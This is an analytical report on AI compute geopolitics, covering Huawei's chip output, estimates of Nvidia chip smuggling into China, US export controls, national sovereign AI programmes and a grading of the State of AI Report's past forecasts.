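| Huawei chip, 2026 | Source of memory | Estimated units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

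The total is 1.5 million chips, nearly twice the 2025 total of 800,000. These chips provide about 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, a little under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. That share reaches 6% at the far end of the study's confidence intervals.

About a third of those 1.5 million chips need foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The forecast depends heavily on how fast CXMT, China's largest memory maker, expands, and outsiders have little information about that.

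Huawei and its customers are acting as they would in a shortage. Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeded supply, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026). DeepSeek reportedly wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia (TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026)). That is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. The 160,000 chips would supply about 80,000 H100-equivalents, as much as Horinger.

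### Smuggling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, long denied that chips were being smuggled. He argued that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" because the servers weigh nearly two tons and are easy to track. Quartz reported that Kessler, the head of BIS, contradicted him.

On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said the smuggling happens after Nvidia has sold its chips to computer manufacturers, who sell servers to data centres and cloud companies. He said the chips' end users are "not my customers". Mollman and Feldman (2026) report his testimony in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

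That admission was against Huang's interest, so it is good evidence that smuggling happens, though it doesn't show how much. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. He added that he had not believed Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company now under scrutiny, was doing so. Senators also questioned him about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He says he gave her no confidential information. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

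A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* is again the best source for quantities. It estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts with allegations from indictments and press investigations, discounts those that might be false, and adds an allowance for undetected cases. This gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one handles, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, China would have obtained most of its AI compute from smugglers.

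The public allegations alone come to nearly 300,000, and two cases account for nine-tenths of that total. In one, the Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly says that only $510 million worth reached China, though prosecutors appear to believe that more than half did. In the other, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of 50,000 is suspicious, but it doesn't prove where the processors went. If both cases failed, the export-end estimate would fall sharply, but the dealer count would not change.

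A third clue is a mismatch in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI says this is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, but there are also innocent explanations. For example, if a company ships Malaysian servers to Hong Kong and then to the mainland, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia.

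Huang's remedy is Fleet Intelligence, a technology that helps verify a chip's location. He conceded that some customers and countries may not accept it, and those with something to hide are likely to be among them.

### Have the controls preserved a lead?

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that export controls have worked and that Washington should keep them. Its paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes too far in stating that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. A hundred times Epoch AI's figure for Huawei in 2026 would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia is shipping this year.

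The think tank's warning about the H200 is better supported. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce before 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so three million of them would provide more computing power than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. They would also more than double China's total computing power, which Epoch AI's figures imply was roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

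The American lead in compute is very large, and the controls on memory and equipment help explain why China can't close it with chips made in its own factories. The chip controls' contribution to that lead is less certain, because Chinese labs are also short of money. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan blamed both export controls and limited capital. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. With that income, they would have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls.

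The United States has about seven times China's compute, but its models are roughly four to eight months ahead, a smaller lead than one might expect. Chinese labs have rented chips abroad, learned from American models and made their own models cheaper to run. Benaich's 2024 verdict still holds on this point.

But the controls' benefit may lie in limiting China's total compute rather than the quality of its models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, and argued that total compute would matter more because it would drive economic change and secure technological leadership. A country can get a good model from one good training run, but running millions of agents requires chips continuously. Huawei's inability to supply both its home market and foreign buyers partly supports this view.

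### Are they making China self-sufficient?

Critics of the controls reply that a company cut off from Nvidia becomes Huawei's customer, and that Huawei improves with every customer. Their best example is DeepSeek. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes an exchange in which Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek can't get elsewhere, and DeepSeek does the engineering that makes those chips useful. On 30 September, DeepSeek published versions of its software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027.

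This hurts the United States because software is a large part of why customers stay with Nvidia, and DeepSeek's tools are public, so other Chinese labs can use them. The controls also influenced what Chinese labs make. Rhodium Group attributes their focus on cheap open-weight models largely to constraints that the controls created. Airbnb and DoorDash now use these models.

Controls on finished chips send customers to Huawei, but controls on lithography machines and memory limit what it can sell them. In 2025 Huawei still depended on foreign parts for its best product, the 910C. A teardown found processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Doubling output in 2026 was an achievement, but much of it came from a stockpile that Huawei can use only once.

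China was also likely to pursue self-sufficiency whatever the US did. When the US government allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. The controls have probably sped up the shift to Huawei, but China's restrictions on the H20 suggest they are not the only cause.

### Would selling keep China dependent?

Huang draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argues that if Chinese companies can buy American chips, they will keep writing software for them, and Huawei will lack the customers it needs. He told senators that American companies should be free to sell older generations of chips abroad where the government permits it. Senator Katie Britt, a Republican, called that position "totally unacceptable". Nvidia would earn a great deal from such sales, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

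Chinese engineers' preferences do support him. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the software for Chinese chips was prone to bugs and poorly documented, and predicted that developers would keep training models on Western chips wherever they could get them. SemiAnalysis' earlier *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that DeepSeek still served most of its output on Western hardware and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model.

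Whatever engineers want, US companies can't make China dependent on their chips if Beijing blocks imports. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and the April 2025 ban, so there was demand for it until Beijing intervened. DeepSeek published its Ascend tools more than eight months after Washington had moved to allow H200 sales, so that easing did not stop the move to Huawei. It is unclear how many H200s have reached China, and a large, reliable supply might have had a different effect.

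Dependence on chips also gives less leverage than it seems to, because a ban affects only future supply. Events so far support Huang's position least of the three. Epoch AI provides modest support for it, noting that demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall, at least at first, when Washington lifted the H20 restriction.

### China's counter-lever

China can respond to chip controls by restricting exports of rare earths. It refines most of the world's supply of these metals, which are used in the magnets in electric motors, missiles and much industrial machinery. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several of them. In October it announced wider restrictions, but it suspended most of these after Trump and Xi reached a truce later that month.

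China's rare-earth restrictions pushed the United States to partly roll back its export controls. According to SemiAnalysis, Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to get China to restart shipments of key materials. The consulting firm DGA Group's *2026 AI Decrypted Report* (2026) likewise describes the rollbacks as a response to the restrictions. Beijing itself then restricted the H20, so it may have cared less about getting the chip than about showing that the controls were negotiable.

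The United States might still do better than China in a long cut-off. Epoch AI traced chips through national accounts and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. But a magnet shortage does damage sooner than a chip shortage, because a car factory without magnets stops within weeks, while a lab that can't buy new chips still has its old ones. Magnets are therefore the more urgent problem for a president who wants a deal this year.

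The remote-access rule came out in the same month that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, so the rare-earth threat has not stopped Washington from tightening controls. The H20's history gives some reason to doubt that the rule will survive the next round of bargaining.

### What customs records leave out

Customs officers record goods by product code, which works badly for AI chips because most of them cross borders inside servers. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) shows that chip statistics can be far off even for an open economy. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and should import about 15% of global production, yet it reports only $40 billion of chip imports, or 3% of the world total. United Nations figures also treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate, so a chip that passes through Hong Kong can appear as an export twice.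 Epoch AI's database has to correct for such problems, and the accuracy of its percentages depends on those corrections.

Counting data centers instead of servers leaves other gaps. In its comparison of AI clusters, the Federal Reserve (2026) counts Chinese systems only if researchers have verified them, and it warns readers to treat the result as a lower bound. Epoch AI also points out that most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on. A server in Malaysia rented by a Chinese lab counts as Malaysian in the trade data. If such rentals are near the top of the published range, China's 10% share badly understates what its labs can use.

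None of these records can show what would have happened without controls. As a rough guide, Nvidia told investors in late 2023 that China and other places affected by the rules had brought in about 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue over the previous few quarters. If China alone had kept a share like that, it would have at least twice the compute it has now. But its share might have fallen anyway, because American cloud companies have since raised their spending enormously, Chinese labs have had much less money, and Beijing might have restricted purchases. A reasonable guess is that the controls deprived China of a substantial part of the compute it would otherwise have had, perhaps as much as half, and that smuggling and rentals made up some of the loss.

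## National AI spending and what it buys

Unlike Chinese labs, most governments can legally buy American AI chips, and many now buy them to depend less on the United States. Benaich added up the pledges in a selection of these sovereign AI programmes and got about $138 billion. In the launch essay, he says the money is for compute access, infrastructure and domestic development. Some programmes are still choosing suppliers, while others have begun to deliver capacity. He doesn't name the programmes there, or say how many years the pledges cover or how much governments have spent so far.

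One or two programmes could make up most of the $138 billion total. France announced €109 billion of public and private investment in AI infrastructure in February 2025, then worth more than $110 billion, according to TrendAI's *Building Sovereign AI*, a page by a security vendor. If Benaich counted all of it, the other programmes in his selection share less than $30 billion. The French state's own part is much smaller, at €23 billion according to CBINEWS's *Token经济* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article that gives no breakdown. Depending on which figure Benaich used, the total could be mainly French or spread across a wide group of countries.

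Spending totals can also be unclear about whose money they include. Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*, written for investors, credits Japan with putting $41 billion into an 11% stake in OpenAI. The investor was SoftBank, a private company, so the stake gives the Japanese government no say over OpenAI's models.

### Setting the sums side by side

Benaich puts several other figures near the $138 billion:

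| Sum | Amount | Kind of figure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected sovereign AI programmes | about $138 billion | Pledges | Not given in the essay |
| Nvidia's sovereign AI revenue | more than $30 billion | Completed sales | Fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026 |
| Capital spending by four American hyperscalers | about $733 billion | Companies' own guidance | 2026 |
| EU gigafactories, first contribution | €1 billion | Public money | Not given in the essay |
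| EU gigafactories, whole plan | up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private | Funding target | Not given in the essay |

The hyperscalers' $733 billion comes to about $2 billion a day, so they spend the equivalent of the selected government pledges, $138 billion in total, in 69 days. If governments paid out that sum over five years, which is only a guess, they would spend about $28 billion a year, less than 4% of what the four companies spend. At $1.15 to the euro, the full €30 billion for the gigafactories equals 17 days of hyperscaler spending, and the first €1 billion equals 14 hours.

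These ratios give a sense of scale, but the sums measure different things. A later government can cancel a pledge, whereas much of the hyperscalers' spending this year has already gone into buildings and equipment. The hyperscalers' total also includes projects other than AI infrastructure, such as Amazon's warehouses. In June, Benaich used an estimate of $450 billion a year for American technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure alone. The selected pledges equal 31% of that figure, compared with 19% of the hyperscalers' total.

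The sums also overlap. When a ministry pays for a data centre, the builder spends much of the money on chips, so the same dollar can be counted in both the pledges and Nvidia's revenue. Hyperscalers also buy from Nvidia, and some of their data centres are in the countries that want to depend less on hyperscalers.

Benaich warns that the European and American figures measure different things and that the gigafactory plan is only part of European investment. The figures still support his point that American companies can pay for data centres from their own balance sheets, while European officials have to gather commitments from governments and investors.

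Nvidia's revenue is the most certain number in the table because customers have already paid it. Its $30 billion of sales in one year is large compared with $138 billion of pledges over an unstated period. Either governments are spending the pledged money quickly or Nvidia defines "sovereign" more broadly than Benaich does. The second seems more likely, because Nvidia decides which customers count as sovereign and has a commercial interest in making the category look big.

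### What CNAS counts

An index of individual projects from CNAS, a Washington think tank, is a better source than any of these totals. CNAS published it in April 2026 and has since updated it with data to June. The index excludes the United States and China.

CNAS's methodology document, *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), sets three tests for including a project. First, the project must have material government support, which means both a formal instrument, such as a law or contract, and a contribution, such as money, land or computing time. Second, it must have an explicit national purpose, whether security, economic or cultural. Third, it must involve substantial work on infrastructure, models or data. The government must contribute at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for models and data. If the budget is secret, the researchers judge the scale from evidence such as the amount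 of hardware.

The infrastructure must be in the country or, for shared programmes, in the region. CNAS also requires a project to have been announced or become active after 1 December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. A ministry's ordinary subscriptions to an American chatbot don't qualify, and neither does a product that a company markets as sovereign without government backing. Each entry is listed as announced, in procurement, in development or operational.

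*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) counts 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries and the European Union as of June 2026. Of these, 59% are for infrastructure, 32% for models and 9% for data. Governments launched 51 of the projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026. Launches were already frequent before Washington's directive cut off access to Fable 5, though they had slowed slightly. The data end too early to show whether the directive sped them up again.

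Many countries take part, but two in five have only one project, and the ten countries with the largest totals account for about 90% of the disclosed money. The United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. The paper warns against treating these totals as spending, because its sources mix announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already paid. The index can't consistently separate these, so it doesn't show how much governments have delivered.

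Benaich cites the index to support his remark that countries keep returning to the same foreign vendor. CNAS found Nvidia's processors in 45% of infrastructure projects, or about 49 of roughly 109. The true share is probably higher, since some entries don't specify a chip. More than three-fifths of infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so at least half of all such projects are partly American.

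Since April, the share of projects that disclose no foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37%. Governments may be relying more on domestic suppliers, or some of the new projects may not have chosen suppliers yet. A project with no announced partner can still run on Nvidia's chips.

CNAS's percentages also give every project equal weight, so a shared computing centre at the University of Cape Town with a grant of about $4.2 million counts as much as a $3.54 billion programme in Abu Dhabi.

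### Abu Dhabi rents at home

Abu Dhabi is an example of a government buying AI capacity without first building a domestic industry. It sponsors a sovereign AI cloud that has been running since late 2025. The cloud has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors in Oracle's Abu Dhabi cloud region and uses infrastructure from the local company G42. Oracle, an American company, operates the cloud, and Deloitte helps to install it. Officials want to run the world's first fully "AI-native" government by 2027 and keep sensitive data in the emirate.

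Dividing Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion budget by 4,000 processors gives nearly $900,000 each, many times the price of a chip. The budget must therefore cover much more than chips, probably including software and services for government departments. Using it to measure compute would badly overestimate how much Abu Dhabi has.

The emirate gets fast, modern computing and control over where its data is stored, but it still depends on Washington, because the US government could order Oracle to withdraw service much as it ordered Anthropic to. The Emirates have hedged slightly against this dependence by using Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model in one of their national projects.

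Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, reports that Stanford researchers reached a similar conclusion about products from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. Governments that buy them gain more control over location and jurisdiction, but the underlying technology remains American. Dependence varies, though. Microsoft sells a version of its cloud for government sites with no outside connection, which should be harder to switch off from abroad than an ordinary cloud region.

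### South Korea trains its own

South Korea's government is paying companies to train models from scratch. In December 2025 a consortium led by the phone company SK Telecom released A.X K1, an open-weight model with 519 billion parameters that uses about 33 billion of them for each token. Its licence permits free commercial use. The Ministry of Science and ICT provided grants, while SK Telecom obtained the processors itself. The developers said they aimed to reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models and to represent Korean language and culture better.

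The main training run took about 73 days on Nvidia H200s, starting with 1,024 and growing to 1,536, which is between 1.8 million and 2.7 million processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the run would cost roughly $5 million to $8 million, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. A country can evidently train a large model for a tiny fraction of the amounts pledged.

A frontier model is another matter. A common rule of thumb puts training operations at six times the active parameters times the number of tokens:

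6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^24

South Korea's A.X K1 was trained with a fifth of the compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. South Korea still trains on Nvidia's chips, although the consortium behind A.X K1 includes Rebellions, a Korean chip designer. If the United States stopped selling chips to South Korea, A.X K1 would keep working, but its successors would be harder to train.

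### India spreads its bets

India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country. Its national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of $1.1 billion, less than a third of the planned cost of Abu Dhabi's cloud programme. The mission supports Sarvam AI, a start-up that built a 105-billion-parameter model for Indian languages. In the first half of 2026 India added four infrastructure programmes, and the states of Tamil Nadu and Odisha started projects of their own. India also has a national platform for datasets, AIKosha. CNAS lists India with South Korea, Britain and Taiwan among the few places with working programmes for compute, models and data.

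Sacra notes that Indian government platforms still run on Amazon's cloud. India seems to be paying for skills and for models in languages that American labs may serve less well, while continuing to rent wherever that is easier. This approach is cheap and leaves many options open, but it would not keep government platforms running if Amazon had to leave.

### Europe looks for investors

The EU's gigafactories are planned AI data centres that would each hold roughly 100,000 processors. CBINEWS put the whole plan at about €20 billion in July. Benaich's October figures come to €30 billion if governments contribute the maximum and investors the minimum. He says a single American site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, has more than half a million processors.

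The first €1 billion would pay for only €10,000 per processor at a single site. A top Nvidia chip alone costs well over that, and the site also needs a building and a power connection. The plan therefore depends on private investors, who are supposed to supply at least two-thirds of the money and will want to know who is going to rent the capacity.

European customers often choose American clouds. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* describes DeepL, a translation company in Cologne that had made sovereignty its main selling point. In April 2026 DeepL told customers that it was entering a partnership with Amazon and would no longer process data only on its own servers. The article argues that each European attempt to escape dependence on American clouds risks deepening it, because AI companies need the three big American clouds to grow.

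Governments could create demand for gigafactories by requiring European hosting. A gigafactory with guaranteed public customers would be a much safer investment than one that had to compete with Amazon for them on price. But governments disagree about how far the requirement should go. France already requires European hosting for sensitive work. The Commission reportedly wants to limit restrictions to sensitive public data, and the Netherlands and the Nordic and Baltic countries prefer measures to reduce risk over a strict European-only rule, according to a brief by ICLE, an American law-and-economics institute that opposes a blanket rule.

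Europe also has many smaller machines that are further along. France added 112 AMD processors to its Adastra supercomputer for €25 million, and researchers already use them. In Galicia, Spain and the EU are developing a $97 million centre for health AI. These projects help scientists and start-ups, but they are far too small to train a frontier model.

### Benaich's case for building

About a week after the June directive, Benaich published *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty* on Air Street Press, expanding on remarks he had made to leaders of frontier labs. He argues that the debate about AI risk has focused on how capable the systems are and neglected who controls access to them. Hospitals, banks and defence ministries increasingly depend on American models, so a single order from Washington could affect all of them. He calls this dependence "renting intelligence".

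He then argues that AI is beginning to help improve AI, so a country that falls behind may find the gap harder to close every month. Once AI drives research and production across the economy, he adds, a country without its own frontier model loses control of an input to every industry. He concludes that Europe has only the time it takes to set up a computing cluster, so it can't plan to enter the race in ten years.

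He accepts that Europe can't match American spending. His goal is "leverage", meaning a credible model on European soil that is good enough for Europe to survive a cutoff. European negotiators could then ask for access while having an alternative. He complains that they did the opposite in June, when the G7 leaders met in Évian and floated a "trusted partners" scheme to regain the access they had just lost.

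He wants governments to become demanding early customers, companies to own models and compute where it matters most, and universities to take less from the businesses their researchers start. He cites as a precedent a 2016 British scheme that let financial start-ups test products on real customers under supervision, and he credits it with helping London become a centre for financial technology. The comparison is weak for frontier models because an AI lab needs billions of euros of computing, whereas those start-ups mostly needed permission.

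In October he set a more practical goal. Europe should have enough domestic capability to keep essential work going through a cutoff, and something to bargain with, possibly data centre space and land that already has power. American companies are short of places to build, so a European government with electricity to offer has something they want. It would still need those companies to run their models, and he points out that a domestic data centre gives no control over the models inside it. He admits that energy prices would first have to fall and planning permission would have to become faster.

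Benaich's goal is in some tension with his argument about time. If leading models keep pulling away, a model that is good enough this year won't be good enough for long, and Europe would have to keep paying for new ones. Benaich accepts this and asks for sustained spending on successive generations. He doesn't give a total, so it's hard to say whether the fallback would be cheap or cost nearly as much as competing with the leading models.

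Benaich also quickly dismisses the cheapest fallback. A European hospital, for example, could keep a strong Chinese open-weight model on a local server and switch to it if American access ended. He thinks building on Chinese models would replace one dependency with a "thornier" one. That is a fair worry for permanent infrastructure, but it matters less for a cutoff of a few weeks or months, since a downloaded model would keep working.

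Air Street owns stakes in European AI companies, so it would benefit directly if governments bought early from start-ups or universities took smaller stakes in them. His most expensive proposal would be less direct help to the five holdings he names in the launch essay, because none of them mainly makes general-purpose language models. The danger of a cutoff is real regardless of the fund's interests, but those interests are a reason to be more careful with his account of which remedies work.

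Readers who replied on Benaich's newsletter mostly accepted the description of Europe as a tenant. One argued that a domestic model doesn't have to be at the frontier as long as nobody can cut it off, and added that customers can't inspect or audit the models they rent. Another agreed that Europe needs far more electricity but objected to calling its climate target insanity.

A reader of Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* made a different case for European models, in reply to the argument that competition will keep model makers from overcharging. The reader wrote that supporters of sovereignty know Europe will rely on American technology for a long time, and want European-owned assets for growth and diversification. Competition protects customers from high prices. It also helped in June, when the order covered one company and its customers could switch to another, but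 it would do little against an order that covered every American lab.

### The case for managed dependence

Several institutes think most governments should spend their money differently. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that countries gain a lasting advantage by deploying AI quickly across their economies and public services. Frontier development needs so much capital, talent and energy that it will probably stay with a few companies. The institute advises against building everything at home, which it calls the "instinctive response".

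Brookings (2026) adds that AI depends on international research, supply chains and data that no country can fully separate from. It accepts many of the aims behind sovereign AI but expects some to be counterproductive. *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (World Economic Forum, 2026) likewise recommends that countries build on their existing strengths and manage the risks of dependence instead of building every layer themselves. Computer Weekly's *Davos 2026* reported that an earlier paper by the Forum and the consultancy Bain called this approach "strategic interdependence".

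WITSA, a technology industry alliance, ranked 128 economies and found that countries are becoming most alike in what governments can buy or legislate, such as compute and national strategies. They differ much more in how well they form companies that turn research into products. This suggests that buying more public compute won't put a country ahead, though having some may still be necessary.

Britain is perhaps the clearest case of a rich country that has chosen a middle course. Chatham House considers fully homegrown AI economically and practically unrealistic for Britain. According to Al Habtoor Research Centre's *European Tech Sovereignty*, the government has set up a £500 million Sovereign AI Unit to promote growth and strengthen national security. The hyperscalers spend that much in less than eight hours, so the unit has to choose a few things to do well.

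For most countries, the institutes are right about the budget. Papua New Guinea, Ghana and Paraguay all entered the CNAS index in 2026, and none of them could train a series of competitive models. Spending heavily on trying would leave less money for the teachers, doctors and officials who could already be using existing models.

The weakness in the argument is that managing dependence also requires the supplying side's cooperation, and in June no contract with Anthropic could protect its foreign customers. Rapid adoption also makes a cutoff more damaging, because a health service that has rebuilt its work around a foreign model has more to lose than one that hasn't. A country that follows the Tony Blair Institute's advice therefore needs a fallback more than a slow adopter does. CNAS, which wants the United States to be other countries' preferred partner, concedes that Washington must first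 make access more predictable and reliable.

Benaich and his opponents disagree less than their titles suggest, since he wouldn't build everything and they would still address the risk. They differ over whether a large, rich bloc should keep paying for its own general-purpose models. The answer depends on how likely a long cutoff is, how much damage it would do and how much of that damage a weaker model would prevent. Neither side has estimated these, and a single 18-day cutoff is too little evidence for an estimate. It would be reasonable to fund the cheap measures first, such as keeping tested open-weight models on domestic hardware for hospitals and emergency services, and to decide separately on the expensive series of European models.

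### What small models can do

Some governments have found uses for domestic models that will never reach the frontier. Switzerland trained one, Apertus, from scratch. The canton of Ticino then adapted it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model does this better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. Because the canton can run the model itself, it doesn't have to send the documents to a foreign company.

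The comparison doesn't show that Switzerland needed to train its own model, because Ticino adapted Apertus for the task and another open-weight model might have done as well if adapted the same way. Showing that would require adapting both and testing them on the same documents. But Ticino's officials needed only a model that translated well enough and that they could control.

By June 2026, CNAS had counted 21 national models trained from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. All 21 are far behind the frontier, and none could replace a leading model for long programming or research tasks.

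Most other countries adapt an existing open-weight model, which is cheaper. Of the 25 projects that disclose which model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. Six projects, including national projects in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, used models from the French company Mistral, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Chinese models were rare in such projects before 2025 but now appear in six countries.

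These countries can keep the models they have, but they depend on someone else to publish the next one. Consensus Drift points out that if Meta keeps its future frontier models closed, many national projects will have to find a new base model. Mistral comes closest to being a leading open-weight lab outside the United States and China, so a European government that wants to avoid both has few options besides Mistral. Teams that have trained a model from scratch, such as the Swiss and Korean ones, know how to make another.

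## The report's forecasts and their record

Most of Benaich's claims about governments are interpretations of past events, but his forecasts can be checked against what happens later. Each edition usually has about ten forecasts. A year later, he grades each one as a hit, partial or miss and adds a line of explanation. He gives a partial when he was right about the general direction but wrong about a specific condition, such as the size of an event or who would be behind it.

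### The score

An online scorecard, the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), lists every forecast since 2018. The totals are:

| Editions | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 59 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| All | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The last column counts a partial as half a hit:

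score = (hits + partials ÷ 2) ÷ forecasts graded

With half credit for partly correct forecasts, the success rate for all 69 forecasts is (33 + 6.5) ÷ 69, or 57%. The 2025 edition lowered the strict rate by five percentage points but the half-credit rate by only two, because half of its forecasts were partly correct, compared with about one in seven in earlier editions.

Two hits out of ten is a poor result, even allowing for luck. If each forecast had had the same 53% chance of coming true as the earlier ones, Benaich would have scored two or fewer only about 4% of the time. DeepLearning.AI's review, *The Year AI Went Industrial*, had said that most of the 2025 forecasts seemed like "matters of course". It gave the example that AI agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's sales, a forecast that missed.

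Air Street Capital argues that 50% is the wrong benchmark because most of the forecasts concern unlikely events. It adds that someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen could score well without saying anything useful. That is fair, but the 48% hit rate is hard to judge because Benaich doesn't attach probabilities to his forecasts. It would be excellent if the events had a one-in-ten chance and poor if they were nearly certain. Some of his correct forecasts also predicted little change, such as the 2023 forecast that global AI governance would not get far beyond voluntary commitments.

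### Is geopolitics really a weak subject?

For the editions up to 2024, Air Street Capital scores the geopolitics forecasts at 38%, counting partly correct forecasts as half. That ties with investment for the lowest score of any category, while industry forecasts scored 75%. But the 38% comes from only four forecasts. Benaich correctly predicted that a Chinese lab would make a significant research breakthrough. He was wrong that a rich country would block an American or Chinese takeover of a leading machine-learning company, and that Chinese and European defence start-ups would raise $100 million in a year. He gave himself half credit for predicting that a foreign state's investment of at least $10 billion in an American lab would prompt a national security review. If one of the two misses had been correct, the score would have been 63%, above his average.

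The 2025 edition added a hit, a partial and a miss in geopolitics, bringing that category's score to 43% over seven forecasts. The labels are also somewhat arbitrary, since Benaich files forecasts about regulation under policy, where he has done better. Together, the two categories have 14 forecasts and a score of 54%, close to his overall 57%. So the record gives little reason to think he is much worse at forecasting what governments do than at forecasting other subjects.

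Air Street Capital says Nathan Benaich's misses have more to do with timing than direction. In 2018 he and his then co-author, Ian Hogarth, predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They graded the prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls, so the forecast was more useful for identifying the risk than for predicting when it would materialise.

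### The political forecasts of 2025

Six of the ten forecasts in the 2025 edition concerned governments or rivalry between countries. Two of the six were graded as hits, three as partial and one as a miss. None of the other four was graded as a hit. The grades are less reliable than they appear from the totals.

Benaich forecast that a major lab would return to releasing frontier models openly to win over the Trump administration, and he graded this a hit. His evidence is that Poolside released the weights of two models, Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra, Reflection committed to open weights, and major labs backed advocacy for American open-weight models. But he does not include Poolside, Nvidia or Reflection among the labs at the frontier, and he offers no evidence that they acted to please the White House, so "partial" would have been a more accurate grade.

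The evidence for Benaich's other correct forecast is stronger. He predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American labs on a major leaderboard, and in July Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's web development leaderboard. Benaich notes that Kimi K3 led on one task, not in general. On the broader Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese open-weight model in the 2026 slides, from Xiaomi, scored 46 points against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to PyTorchKR. But his forecast required only a lead on a major leaderboard, not one that covered every kind of work.

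Benaich also predicted that Trump would issue an order to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump signed an order in December 2025, but it does not ban anything. Benaich found no Supreme Court ruling against it and graded his forecast a partial. *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*, published earlier on the State of AI Report's site, had set stricter terms. A hit required a Supreme Court ruling, and lower-court injunctions would have supported a partial. If the administration's lawsuits did not reach the Supreme Court in time, the forecast would be a miss. By those terms, it looks like a miss rather than a partial.

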